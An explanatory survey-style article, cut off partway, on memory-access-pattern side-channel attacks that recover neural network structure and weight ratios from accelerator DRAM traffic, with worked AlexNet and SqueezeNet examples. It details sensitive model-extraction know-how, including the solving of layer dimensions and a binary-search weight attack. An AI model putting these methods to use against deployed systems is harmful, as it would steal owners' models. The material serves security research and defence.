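# Memory-access-pattern side-channel attacks on neural network accelerators

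## How an accelerator uses memory and what an observer can see

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, built to run neural networks. It has many arithmetic units and a small on-chip buffer. The networks it runs are usually far larger than the buffer, so most of their data sits off the chip in DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, and pieces of it move back and forth during the computation. In a memory-access-pattern attack, the attacker records which memory locations the accelerator reads and writes, and when, then tries to work out what network produced the record. This kind of leak is called a side channel, an unintended observable effect of a computation that carries information about its secrets.

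The secret is most often the network's structure, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) count model architectures among developers' core intellectual property in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks and defences. Knowing the structure also helps an attacker carry out other attacks. Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* that the attacker usually goes on to build a network of the same dimensions, query the victim to label a training set, and train the copy until it is about as accurate as the original. The attacker can then use the copy to design inputs that fool the original. Researchers first recovered a network from encrypted memory traffic in 2018.

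### Layers and their sizes

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which are the multipliers in those sums, and they stay fixed during inference, when the network processes new inputs. The array that one layer writes and the next layer reads is a feature map. In an image network, it has a height, a width and a number of channels (a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue).

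Fully connected and convolutional layers hold nearly all of a neural network's weights, as *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of every input. In a convolutional layer, each output depends only on a small window of the input, and the same weights are used at every window position. The weights that produce one output channel form a filter. A 3×3 filter over 64 input channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, and a layer with 64 output channels needs 64 such filters.

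A simple non-linear function usually follows, most commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and so tends to leave many zeros in feature maps. Many networks also contain pooling layers, which have no weights and shrink a feature map by, for example, keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block.

The width of a convolution's output follows from a short formula, which Dumoulin and Visin (2016) derive in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*:

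O = floor((W − F + 2P)/S) + 1

Here W is the width of the input, F the width of the filter, P the number of zeros that pad each edge and S the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The padded input is W + 2P wide, so a filter that starts at the left edge can move W + 2P − F positions, S at a time. The floor drops a last step that would move the filter past the edge, and the 1 counts the starting position. The same formula applies to height.

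Because of the floor in the formula, the output size does not always determine the input size. With a 3×3 filter, stride 2 and padding 1, inputs 5 and 6 wide both give an output 3 wide. Dumoulin and Visin show that, in general, when the stride S exceeds 1, S different input sizes give the same output size.

From the dimensions come the data volumes. Take a square layer with C input channels, K output channels and b bytes per value, and leave out the few bias terms:

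- input feature map: W² × C × b bytes
- weights: F² × C × K × b bytes
- output feature map: O² × K × b bytes

Suppose each value takes one byte, and a layer has a 56×56×64 input, 3×3 filters, stride 1, padding 1 and 64 output channels. The output width is (56 − 3 + 2)/1 + 1 = 56, so the input and output each take 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 bytes. The weights take 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 bytes. DRAM transfers data in fixed-size chunks called bursts, commonly 64 bytes each, so the input and output take 3,136 bursts each and the weights take 576.

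Those three numbers reveal a good deal about the layer's dimensions but do not determine them. A layer with a 112×112×16 input, 6×6 filters, stride 2, padding 2 and 64 output channels also reads 200,704 bytes of input and 36,864 bytes of weights, and writes 200,704 bytes. It needs the same number of multiplications, about 115.6 million, so the running time would not obviously distinguish the two layers. Each is a candidate structure, meaning a set of layer dimensions consistent with everything the observer has seen. To narrow the list, the observer needs further constraints, for instance that a layer's input must have the shape of the previous layer's output, or that designers rarely choose 6×6 filters.

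Fully connected layers have quite different proportions. If the same 200,704 values fed a fully connected layer with 1,000 outputs, the weights would fill about 200.7 million bytes and the output only 1,000. An observer who saw only data volumes could still easily tell this layer from the convolution.

### Why most of the data goes off chip

LeNet, an early digit recogniser, has about 60,000 weights, a modest load for a chip at one byte each. VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, has 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, according to Sze and colleagues. Its weights don't fit in a small buffer, and the feature maps also take up memory.

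Designers want to use DRAM as little as possible. *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that one DRAM access uses roughly 100 times as much energy as one multiply-and-add, and that an access to the on-chip buffer can use about 100 times less than one to DRAM. Designers therefore try to have the accelerator use each value many times once it has arrived. Convolutions make this easy because they apply each weight at many window positions, 56 × 56 = 3,136 in the worked example.

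The accelerators relevant to these attacks mostly run a network one layer at a time. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) describes an accelerator that loads a layer's inputs and weights into its buffer, processes them and writes the output feature map back to main memory. When a layer is too big to load whole, the accelerator processes it in pieces called tiles. *DRMap* (2020), a scheme for arranging such data in DRAM, builds on this tiling, moving each tile on a fixed schedule and reusing data already in the buffer.

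An accelerator's dataflow is the rule that determines which values it keeps on chip for reuse and which it fetches again. A weight-stationary design loads a weight into an arithmetic unit and finishes all the work for that weight before loading another. An output-stationary design keeps a partial sum in place until the sum is complete. The choice of dataflow affects memory traffic. Suppose the buffer can hold only half of the example's input at once and has no room to retain the weights between halves. The accelerator then fetches all the weights once for each half, so the weight traffic rises from 576 bursts to 1,152 although the layer has not changed. An observer therefore needs to know or guess the dataflow to interpret the burst counts.

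The memory controller, a circuit between the accelerator and the DRAM, turns requests for data into DRAM commands. Everything the chip sends to DRAM passes through it.

### The memory trace, and what encryption leaves in it

A memory trace is the recorded sequence of memory requests, each with an address, a direction (read or write) and a time. In the simplest case, where the accelerator fetches everything once, the trace of the worked layer consists of 3,712 burst reads and 3,136 burst writes. The accelerator reads the addresses that hold the weights but never writes to them. It writes to the output addresses in this layer and reads them in the next, and this switch from writing to reading marks the layer boundary. Lee, Ashok and colleagues identify this read-after-write dependency as what exposes both the size of a feature map and the timing of a layer.

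Some features limit what an observer can infer. A burst count gives a size only to within 64 bytes. If the accelerator has an on-chip pooling unit, as in the designs that Weerasena and Mishra study, the unpooled feature map may never leave the chip. With 2×2 pooling, the example's output would appear on the bus as 784 bursts, and the observer would have to infer that a larger array had existed.

Encrypting the contents of memory hides little of this. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on ordinary processors by attacking Intel's SGX, a hardware enclave. An enclave is a protected area that the processor isolates even from the operating system and whose data it encrypts before the data leaves the package. The data on the bus was unreadable, but the addresses were unencrypted because off-the-shelf DRAM cannot decrypt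 an address and needs a readable one to find the right row and column. An observer can also still distinguish reads from writes and measure volume and timing, since encryption does not shrink the blocks or, in itself, reschedule the requests. Using only addresses, at 64-byte granularity, the attack recovered sensitive data from a spell checker and a database cache.

Accelerators are in some respects easier to observe than the processors in that experiment. A processor's cache absorbs many of its memory accesses and only the misses reach the bus, so Lee, Jung and colleagues had to find ways to cause more misses. An accelerator's memory traffic tends to follow a schedule that a compiler set in advance. For example, VTA, the open design that Banerjee and colleagues used, has explicit instructions to load, compute and store.

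### Who is in a position to watch

The attacks assume three different kinds of attacker, and much of the disagreement over how serious an attack is comes from disagreement over which kind is realistic.

The outsider who can see the most is a passive observer of the memory bus, the wires between the chip and its DRAM. This attacker sees the full memory trace and the contents, encrypted or not, but needs physical access. Lee, Jung and colleagues list the likely attackers as a cloud provider's own staff, an institution's administrators, or a device's owner who wants what its maker locked inside. An accelerator in a camera or a drone is more exposed to an attack by its owner than one in a guarded data centre.

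The cost of equipment no longer seems a strong reason to dismiss this attacker. The same team listed a bus analyser at $170,000, although it also found others to rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month. It calculated that 64 GiB of recording memory would hold about 14 seconds of address traffic from one common grade of DDR4 memory, which is more than enough time to classify an image. More recently, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, recorded traffic on servers' newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost under $1,000. The trace was incomplete because they recorded only one of many memory channels, and they needed control of the operating system to steer the data of interest onto that channel. They also targeted processors, not accelerators. Chip makers have a reason other than cost for not addressing such physical attacks, which they consider out of scope. Intel (2025) said so in its announcement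 *TEE.fail*, and AMD (2025), in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, planned no mitigations for the same reason.

Packaging memory with the processor may protect it more than policy does. Some accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM stacks inside the same package as the processor. Lee, Ashok and colleagues point out that bus snooping does not apply to this memory, and some threat models therefore treat it as trusted. Their survey also considers an attacker who can alter bus traffic as well as read it, which is a stronger assumption than most structure-recovery work needs.

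A co-tenant is a weaker observer who needs no screwdriver. Cloud operators may let several customers share an accelerator or the memory behind it, and when one customer's network demands more data, the others get less. A co-tenant who keeps requesting data and times the replies can estimate the victim's demand from moment to moment. This attacker learns volume and timing but no addresses and no contents, and can change little beyond slowing the victim down with requests of its own. (A co-tenant might also try Rowhammer, which flips bits in DRAM through rapid access to neighbouring rows, but that is a different attack with a different aim.)

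Banerjee and colleagues argue that an unprivileged co-tenant could measure the bandwidth, but their experiment modelled a malicious hypervisor, the software that manages all the tenants on a machine. They ran an accelerator at 100 MHz on a reconfigurable chip, added a counter for the bytes it read, and sampled the counter 250,000 times a second, or once every 400 clock cycles. An actual tenant would have to infer the bandwidth from its own delays, and would presumably get a noisier signal. The hypervisor's access is realistic, since *SESAME* (2020), a design for protecting shared accelerators, notes that modern chips commonly include precise bandwidth counters for tracking down performance problems.

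The attacker may also be a supplier. Chip designers buy circuit blocks from third parties and send finished designs to outside foundries, and either party could insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit change that stays inactive until a chosen condition (the trigger) occurs and then carries out a harmful action (the payload). What the attacker can see depends on the Trojan's location. Inside the memory controller, it can observe the address, direction and timing of each access, as well as the unencrypted values if encryption happens further out. It can also change them. Lee, Ashok and colleagues mention payloads in the memory controller that modify a layer's outputs on their way to DRAM. Such a Trojan only has to detect the right moment to act, which doesn't require reconstructing the network; a layer boundary or a familiar pattern of reads may be enough.

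Other side channels use different evidence. Power and electromagnetic attacks measure the current a chip draws or the field it radiates. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) reviews these attacks. The CPU-cache attacks in *Memory Under Siege* (Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr, 2025) time accesses to a cache that the attacker and victim share.

### Access patterns and data values

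The access pattern in a memory trace consists of which addresses are accessed, in what order, how often and when, but not the data values. The literature does not always distinguish access patterns from data values, though the distinction determines which defences are relevant. For example, encrypting the data may prevent a Trojan from being triggered by particular numbers in a feature map, if the Trojan's circuit sits beyond the encryption engine. It does not prevent a Trojan from being triggered by a particular sequence of reads and writes.

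Encrypted values can also leak information. Chuang and colleagues attacked server processors that use deterministic memory encryption, which produces the same ciphertext each time the same value is written to the same address. They extracted cryptographic keys by matching these repetitions. The attack requires access to the memory bus, but it reads the encrypted contents, and hiding the addresses would not by itself fix the encryption.

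A plain accelerator's memory access pattern should reveal the network but nothing about the input. Lee, Ashok and colleagues note that these chips generally follow predetermined control, without conditional branches, so two different photographs sent through the same network should produce the same memory requests in the same order. Software on a general-purpose processor can leak information about the input too. In *Privado* (2018), a study of neural networks inside enclaves, the program's memory accesses varied with the data, and a simple classifier learned to guess the category of encrypted images from the addresses accessed in the last layers. The researchers assumed an attacker who could see the entire address trace, which they called a worst case.

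An optimisation called zero pruning can give accelerators the same weakness. It leaves zeros out of stored or computed data to save memory traffic and work, and ReLU produces many zeros. If half of the 200,704 values in the example's output are zero, a pruning accelerator might write a little over half of the 3,136 bursts, because it also has to record where the zeros were. A different photograph would produce a different number of zeros, so the burst count depends on the input, however well the contents are encrypted.

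## 2018: recovering a network from encrypted memory traffic

Hua, Zhang and Suh described the first full attack on an accelerator's memory traffic in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Design Automation Conference, 2018). The attacker can feed inputs to the accelerator and watch its memory bus, where all data is encrypted but addresses are not.

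The paper describes two attacks. One recovers the network's structure from the addresses, volume and timing of memory accesses. The other recovers ratios between a layer's weights and its bias (a constant that the layer adds to each weighted sum). This second attack works only if the accelerator prunes zeros from the feature maps it writes.

### Finding the layers and how they connect

The structure attack first separates the addresses of weights from those of feature maps. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that an address the accelerator only reads must hold a weight, while an address it also writes holds part of a feature map. The accelerator stores each array in one contiguous block, so the block's length gives the array's size.

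When the accelerator reads an address that it wrote earlier, the attacker can tell that a new layer has begun. This read-after-write dependency also shows which earlier layer produced the value, and therefore how the two layers connect.

*Neural ORAM*, a later paper on hiding these accesses, sets out an idealised memory layout for the attack. Every value takes one address, the feature maps follow one another from address 1, and the weights have an area of their own. AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers that Hua and colleagues used as a test case, would look like this:

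| Feature map | Values | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Input image, 227×227×3 | 154,587 | 1 to 154,587 |
| Output of layer 1 | 69,984 | 154,588 to 224,571 |
| Output of layer 2 | 43,264 | 224,572 to 267,835 |
| Output of layer 3 | 64,896 | 267,836 to 332,731 |
| Output of layer 4 | 64,896 | 332,732 to 397,627 |
| Output of layer 5 | 9,216 | 397,628 to 406,843 |

During layer 1, the observer sees reads from the image and the weight area, and writes to addresses from 154,588 upwards. When the accelerator starts reading from address 154,588, layer 2 has begun, and the observer can count 69,984 values in layer 1's output.

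A real accelerator would probably reuse memory. It no longer needs the image after layer 1, so a later layer could overwrite it, and the address ranges of different feature maps would then overlap. The rule still works if the observer matches each read with the most recent write to the same address. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024), which proposes a defence, describes a related signal, the number of bytes the accelerator transfers between writing a value and reading it back. This number roughly indicates the layer's size.

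Tiling makes the traffic harder to interpret because the accelerator may read the same data several times, but an attacker can also learn from the repetition. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) treated the sequence of tiles as a signal and took its Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its repeating components. For the first layer of VGG-16, the transform had three peaks, one for each of the three nested loops in which the accelerator processed the layer, and the peaks matched the loop sizes.

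SqueezeNet, the second test case, has layers that branch and rejoin. It is about as accurate as AlexNet with a fiftieth of the weights. It has two ordinary convolutional layers and eight "fire modules". Each module uses 1×1 filters to reduce the number of channels, passes the result to two parallel layers, one with 1×1 filters and one with 3×3 filters, and joins their outputs along the channel dimension. An accelerator without special hardware for fire modules would run the three convolutions one after another, and the trace would show two layers reading the same earlier output.

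SqueezeNet also has three bypass paths, each of which adds the output of one module to that of a later, non-adjacent module. The software frameworks Caffe and TensorFlow implement this as a separate layer that waits for both feature maps and adds them value by value. Hua and colleagues assume that the accelerator does the same. If so, the bypass appears in the trace as a layer that reads two earlier outputs and no weights. The observer can therefore work out how all the layers connect before finding the dimensions of any of them.

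### From volumes and times to dimensions

For each layer the observer now has three volumes and a running time. As before, W and C are the input's width and channels, F and K the filters' width and number, S the stride and P the padding. O is now the width of the output that reaches memory. If the accelerator pools on chip, the convolution first produces a map of some other width, X, and the pooling window has its own width Fp, stride Sp and padding Pp. With square feature maps and filters, the constraints are:

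- input values: V_in = W² × C
- weights: V_w = F² × C × K
- output values: V_out = O² × K
- convolution: X = floor((W − F + 2P)/S) + 1
- pooling: O = floor((X − Fp + 2Pp)/Sp) + 1, or O = X if there is no pooling
- running time: T is proportional to X² × F² × C × K

The last product is the number of multiply-and-add operations. Each layer's O and K are also the next layer's W and C, so a wrong guess for one layer survives only if it gives the next layer a workable input.

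The attacker knows W and C for the first layer because the attacker supplies the image. Eight unknowns remain (F, K, O, S, P and the three pooling dimensions), and there are too few equations to determine them. But all of them have to be whole numbers, and most combinations make no sense as a design. For example, a stride longer than the filter would skip parts of the input, and padding as wide as the filter would make the accelerator process windows that contain only zeros.

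Dividing the output volume by the weight volume removes K and leaves a simple relation:

O/F = √(C × V_out / V_w)

So the volumes determine the ratio of output width to filter width, but not either width itself. The attacker can try each possible filter width, keep those for which O and K are whole numbers, and then look for combinations of stride, padding and pooling that produce O from W. Each remaining set of dimensions starts a branch, on which the attacker repeats the search for the next layer. The attacker discards a branch if a later layer has no solution.

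The attacker uses running time to infer X, which on-chip pooling hides. The running time T is proportional to X² × V_w, where V_w is the number of weights, so dividing T by V_w gives a figure proportional to X². Liu and colleagues describe this step as eliminating candidate structures whose operation counts don't match the measured times.

### AlexNet and its 24 candidate structures

The second layer of AlexNet shows how two quite different designs can produce the same volumes. Its input is 27×27×96. The accelerator reads 614,400 weights and writes 43,264 values. The relation above gives

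O/F = √(96 × 43,264 / 614,400) = √6.76 = 2.6

The output width is a whole number, so the filter width must be a multiple of 5. A 5×5 filter gives an output 13 wide with 256 channels, and a 10×10 filter gives one 26 wide with 64 channels. A 20×20 filter would need an output 52 wide. Getting that from an input 27 wide would take 22 zeros of padding on each side, which is more than the width of the filter, so only the first two shapes remain.

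Both are possible layers. The 5×5 filter, with stride 1 and padding 2, produces a map 27 wide, which a 3×3 pooling window with stride 2 reduces to 13. This is the real AlexNet layer. The 10×10 filter, with stride 1 and padding 4, produces a map 26 wide and needs no pooling. The volumes agree exactly:

- 5 × 5 × 96 × 256 = 10 × 10 × 96 × 64 = 614,400 weights
- 13 × 13 × 256 = 26 × 26 × 64 = 43,264 output values

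Timing rules out some alternatives. A 5×5 filter with stride 2 and padding 1 would produce an output 13 wide without pooling, and its volumes would match too. But it would need only 23% of the real layer's multiplications, so it would finish far sooner than the layer the observer timed.

Layer 3 does not reveal the error. If the attacker wrongly believes that layer 3 receives a 26×26×64 map, a 6×6 filter with stride 2 and padding 2 still gives the correct 13×13×384 output. The real layer 3 applies 3×3 filters to a 13×13×256 map. Both versions have 884,736 weights and need about 149.5 million multiplications, so these counts don't rule out the wrong one, and the two branches merge after layer 3.

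Layer 4 has only one solution, a 3×3 filter. The ratio of output width to filter width is 13/3, so the filter width must be a multiple of 3. A 6×6 filter would need 9 zeros of padding on each side, and wider filters would need even more padding or would give a fractional number of channels.

The table lists all the configurations that Hua and colleagues found. The weight totals and multiplication counts follow from the dimensions.

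| Layer | Input | Filter, stride, padding | Pooling window, stride | Output | Weights | Multiplications (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227×227×3 | 11×11, 4, 1 | 3×3, 2 | 27×27×96 | 34,848 | 105.4 |
| 1 | 227×227×3 | 11×11, 4, 2 | 4×4, 2 | 27×27×96 | 34,848 | 109.3 |
| 2 | 27×27×96 | 5×5, 1, 2 | 3×3, 2 | 13×13×256 | 614,400 | 447.9 |
| 2 | 27×27×96 | 10×10, 1, 4 | none | 26×26×64 | 614,400 | 415.3 |
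| 3 | 13×13×256 | 3×3, 1, 1 | none | 13×13×384 | 884,736 | 149.5 |
| 3 | 26×26×64 | 6×6, 2, 2 | none | 13×13×384 | 884,736 | 149.5 |
| 4 | 13×13×384 | 3×3, 1, 1 | none | 13×13×384 | 1,327,104 | 224.3 |
| 5 | 13×13×384 | 3×3, 1, 1 | 3×3, 2 | 6×6×256 | 884,736 | 149.5 |
| 5 | 13×13×384 | 6×6, 1, 2 | none | 12×12×64 | 884,736 | 127.4 |
| 5 | 13×13×384 | 2×2, 1, 0 | 3×3, 3 | 4×4×576 | 884,736 | 127.4 |
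| 5 | 13×13×384 | 3×3, 2, 0 | 2×2, 2 | 3×3×1,024 | 3,538,944 | 127.4 |
| 5 | 13×13×384 | 3×3, 2, 0 | 4×4, 1 | 3×3×1,024 | 3,538,944 | 127.4 |
| 5 | 13×13×384 | 3×3, 2, 1 | 3×3, 2 | 3×3×1,024 | 3,538,944 | 173.4 |

Layer 1 has two possible configurations, layers 2 and 3 together have two, layer 4 has one and layer 5 has six, which makes 2 × 2 × 1 × 6 = 24 candidate structures. Layer 5 has the most because a fully connected layer follows it. That layer takes in 9,216 values and has the same number of weights however those values are arranged, so an attacker cannot use it to rule out wrong shapes, as they could with a convolutional layer.

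The figure of 24 is uncertain and depends on which designs the attacker considers plausible. Three of the six configurations for layer 5 have 1,024 output channels and, as printed, would need 3,538,944 weights, four times as many as the real layer has. The observer can count weights and should have ruled these three out, which would leave only 12 candidates. Layer 5's output must be exactly twice as wide as its filter, so an output 3 wide would need a filter 1.5 wide. The list also includes only pooling windows that fit their input exactly. If the accelerator rounds down when pooling, a 2×2 window with stride 2 would also reduce 27 to 13 in layer 2 with the same number of multiplications, and the list would grow.

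The number of candidates also depends on the timing. The two versions of layer 2 differ by about 7% in their multiplications, and the true layer 5 differs from the 6×6 alternative by about 15%. Since Hua and colleagues kept all of these, their timing test must have been loose. An attacker who could trust the timing to within 5% would have only two candidates left, which differ only in the padding and pooling of layer 1. The timing may not be that reliable, because a layer's running time also depends on how long the accelerator waits for memory and how many of its arithmetic units the layer uses.

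The number of times the accelerator reads each input value could also help distinguish some candidate networks that otherwise fit the traffic equally well. Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that an accelerator uses the same input with many filters, so repeated reads indicate the number of output channels. If it processes 32 filters at a time and fetches the input again for each group, it reads the input of layer 2 eight times for 256 channels and twice for 64. The attacker has to know the dataflow to use this, and Weerasena and Mishra later based an attack on the dataflow.

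Hua and colleagues dealt with the remaining ambiguity by training all 24 candidates. Top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which a network's first guess was right, ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. The original AlexNet scored 57.3% in their chart, below three of the other candidates, so training separates good structures from bad ones but cannot identify the original. This matters little to an attacker who only wants a network of similar quality, since the best candidate was slightly more accurate than the original. But an attacker who wants to design inputs that fool the original would need to know whether a network with 10×10 filters makes the same mistakes as one with 5×5 filters, which accuracy alone does not show.

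Attacks through other side channels have produced lists of similar length. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Cache Telepathy, an attack through the caches of ordinary processors, reduced the possible structures of VGG-16 from 5.4 trillion to 16.

### SqueezeNet and repeated modules

The number of candidates could grow very quickly with the number of layers. For SqueezeNet, Hua and colleagues found nine configurations for the first convolutional layer, 12 for the fire modules and two for the last convolutional layer. If each of the eight modules could take any of the 12 configurations independently, there would be 9 × 12⁸ × 2 combinations, or about 7.7 billion. Hua and colleagues report only 329 valid combinations, though training that many networks would still take a lot of computation.

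They then assumed that the designers had given all eight fire modules the same structure (presumably the same filter widths and strides, since the channel counts vary along the network). Large networks usually repeat one building block many times because this makes them easier to design. Under this assumption, only one configuration remains for the modules and one for the last layer. The first layer still has nine options, so nine candidate structures remain.

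Hua and colleagues trained these nine candidates for only three epochs each, an epoch being one pass through the training data. That was enough to produce large differences in accuracy, so an attacker could drop the weak candidates early. The nine runs total 27 epochs, less than half of the around 70 that SqueezeNet's designers used to train it once.

This makes the attack more practical for deep networks than their layer count suggests, but only for those that follow the convention. A network with irregular modules, such as one designed by automated search, would leave the attacker with the longer list. The attacker also can't easily check the assumption from the trace, because the volumes fit all 329 combinations equally well.

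### Weights from pruned zeros

The weight attack needs only the write traffic. It exploits zero pruning, which several accelerator designs had adopted by 2018. If the accelerator skips writing the zeros that ReLU produces, a write shows that a result was positive, although encryption hides how large it was.

Take the smallest possible case, with one input x, one weight w and one bias b:

y = max(0, wx + b)

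Let w = 0.5 and b = −0.2. With x = 0 the sum is −0.2, ReLU turns it into zero and the accelerator writes nothing. As x increases, the sum rises and reaches zero at x = 0.4. Above that value the accelerator writes a result. Call this threshold x*. At the threshold wx* + b = 0, so

w/b = −1/x*

Here −1/0.4 = −2.5, which is indeed 0.5 divided by −0.2. The attacker has learned the ratio without decrypting anything.

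The attacker finds the threshold x* by binary search, as Mohammadi and colleagues describe. For example, if x can range from 0 to 1, the attacker might try 0.5 and see a write, then 0.25 and 0.375 and see none, then 0.4375 and see a write. These four inferences place x* between 0.375 and 0.4375, so the ratio is between −2.67 and −2.29. Each further inference halves the interval for x*.

The resolution of the input limits the precision. If x has 256 levels, as a pixel value often does, the search stops between 102/256 and 103/256, so the ratio is between −2.51 and −2.49. The result is much coarser when the weight is large compared with the bias. If the true ratio is −50, then x* = 0.02, and the nearest levels only place the ratio between about −51 and −43. In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues call the precision of the published attack remarkable but give no error figure.

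In a real filter many weights contribute to each output, so the attacker has to isolate them. Liu and colleagues describe doing this with inputs that activate only certain parts of the network. This is possible, for example, with a black image containing a single bright pixel and a 3×3 filter with stride 1 and no padding. If the pixel is in the top left corner, only one window covers it, and there it is multiplied by the filter's top left weight. All the other outputs depend on the bias alone. If the bias is negative, those outputs are zero, and the first write to appear gives the threshold for that weight. The next pixel to the right lies in two windows. In one of them it is multiplied by the weight whose threshold the attacker already has, so the other threshold belongs to the filter's second weight. The attacker can work through the whole filter in this way, one colour channel at a time.

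Some weights do not respond to a single pixel. If a weight and the bias are both negative and pixels cannot be negative, the sum never becomes positive. A weight smaller in size than the bias also has no threshold between 0 and 1. A second pixel helps in both cases. For two inputs in the same window, dividing w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0 by b gives

1 + (w₁/b)x₁ + (w₂/b)x₂ = 0

Suppose the attacker knows that w₁/b = −2.5 and sets x₁ to 0.5, which turns the output on. If raising x₂ to 0.5 turns it off, then 1 − 1.25 + 0.5 × (w₂/b) = 0, so w₂/b = 0.5. With b = −0.2, w₂ is −0.1. Each threshold the attacker finds adds one such equation.

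The number of inferences is large but not prohibitive. Each filter in the first layer of AlexNet has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, so trying all 256 levels of one pixel for each weight would take 92,928 inferences. The same images would serve all 96 filters if the observer can tell the output channels apart by address. The weights that need a second pixel would require more inferences.

The attack yields ratios, not weights. The sign of the bias is easy to find, because with a black image the accelerator writes results only if the bias is positive. Its size remains unknown, so for each filter the attacker has all the weights up to one common factor. For AlexNet's first layer, 96 unknown factors would replace 34,848 unknown weights. The missing factor is less of an obstacle than it seems. For any positive number s,

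max(0, s × z) = s × max(0, z)

so if a copied filter produces results that are all s times too large, the next layer can compensate by dividing the corresponding weights by s. The copy would then compute the same function as the original.

The next layer's weights are harder to get, because the method depends on setting a layer's inputs freely, and an outsider can do this only for the first layer. Layer 2's inputs are layer 1's outputs, so the attacker would have to find images that make layer 1 produce suitable patterns, and errors in the recovered ratios would carry over. Pooling makes even the first layer's weights harder to recover. If the accelerator keeps only the largest value in each block before writing, a write shows only that at least one result in the block was positive, and a large weight can mask a smaller one.

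Cryptographers who try to extract networks without a side channel also look for the inputs at which a ReLU unit switches on, called "critical points". *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that locate these points from a network's outputs alone, which works for small or simple networks with high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit. An accelerator that prunes zeros exposes them directly. Exact weights are much harder to recover from power measurements. Even in the paper's noise-free simulation, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover all the weights of a small image classifier, although fewer than ten were enough to recover an encryption key.

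### How much the attacks assume

The structure attack relies on the accelerator writing each layer's output to DRAM before it starts the next layer. Some accelerators could instead fuse two layers, keeping the feature map between them on chip. If AlexNet's layers 3 and 4 were fused, the attacker would see what looked like a single layer with a 13×13×256 input, 2,211,840 weights and 64,896 output values. The relation for O/F would then give √(338/45), which is irrational, so no single layer would fit. The attacker would realise that something was wrong, and might guess the reason, but would have to search over pairs of layers with an unseen feature map between them.

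The equations also assume that the observer counts every access. Small errors matter because the method looks for exact whole-number solutions. In AlexNet's layer 2, an error of up to 1% in the volumes would allow any number of channels from 254 to 258 with a 5×5 filter, though an attacker would probably still choose 256, since designers like round numbers. Random errors offer little protection anyway. Shrivastava and Sarangi point out that a layer's true volume is the same on every run, so an attacker who can repeat the measurement can average the noise away. A constant error, such as traffic from another part of the chip that always accompanies the layer, would be harder to remove.

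Precision is a bigger problem for the weight attack, because the observer has to notice a single value appearing in memory, but DRAM traffic moves in whole bursts. If the bias is negative and the rest of the feature map is zero, the first positive result may cause a burst where there was none, which is easy to see. If the bias is positive, nearly all the outputs are already non-zero, and one more or one fewer may not change the number of bursts. An accelerator that packs its non-zero values tightly would therefore hide many of the thresholds that would be visible if it wrote each value separately.

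Knowing the input size is the least demanding of the assumptions, because an attacker who feeds images to the accelerator knows their dimensions. An observer who can't choose the images can sometimes work out the dimensions from the number of values. AlexNet's input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values, and because 227 is prime, no other square image wider than 1 has the same number. But a 224 × 224 × 3 image, another common size, has as many values as a 112 × 112 × 12 or 56 × 56 × 48 map, though most observers would guess three channels. Knowing the image size also lets the attacker work out how many bytes the accelerator uses for each value. If later layers use the same format, the attacker can then convert their traffic volumes into numbers of values.

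The two attacks were published together but are not easy to combine. The weight attack requires pruning, which makes the structure attack less reliable because the number of values written is no longer O² × K. An accelerator that stores pruned weights in compressed form would distort the weight count in the same way. In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi note that attacks based on the link between dimensions and memory traffic fail on sparse or compressed networks, which is why researchers later developed separate attacks for sparse accelerators. An attacker who already knows the structure, perhaps because the owner used a published design, can attack the weights directly. Otherwise, the attacker has to recover the dimensions from traffic that varies from one image to the next.

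## 2019–2021: inferring structure from coarser memory signals

The 2018 structure attack requires a complete memory trace from a chip that runs one layer at a time. Neither condition holds on graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose parallel chips that run many neural networks. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) attacked a GPU by training a neural network to recognise layers from imprecise measurements of memory traffic. In 2021 Banerjee and colleagues used only the amount of data an accelerator read over time, without any addresses.

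### Why exact equations fail on a GPU

A GPU runs a neural network as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one step. The network's designer specifies layers, and a software library such as Nvidia's cuDNN chooses the kernels at run time. An earlier version of the study, *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), reports that cuDNN had seven ways to compute a convolution. One convolution could take more than ten kernels, and a typical network used between 65 and 1,500.

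The variety of convolution methods makes layer boundaries hard to find. Some methods first transform the input to reduce the number of multiplications, and the kernel that does this writes its result to memory for the next kernel to read. That read-after-write dependency looks like a layer boundary but occurs within a layer. The variety of methods also rules out the approach of *Cache Telepathy* (2018), a CPU-cache attack that counts matrix-multiplication calls.

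Caches distort the observed data volumes. If a feature map is still in the GPU's cache when the next kernel needs it, the read never reaches the memory bus, so the observer undercounts. The GPU also scatters a program's addresses across physical memory, so an array may not occupy one contiguous block.

### Recognising layers as a sequence

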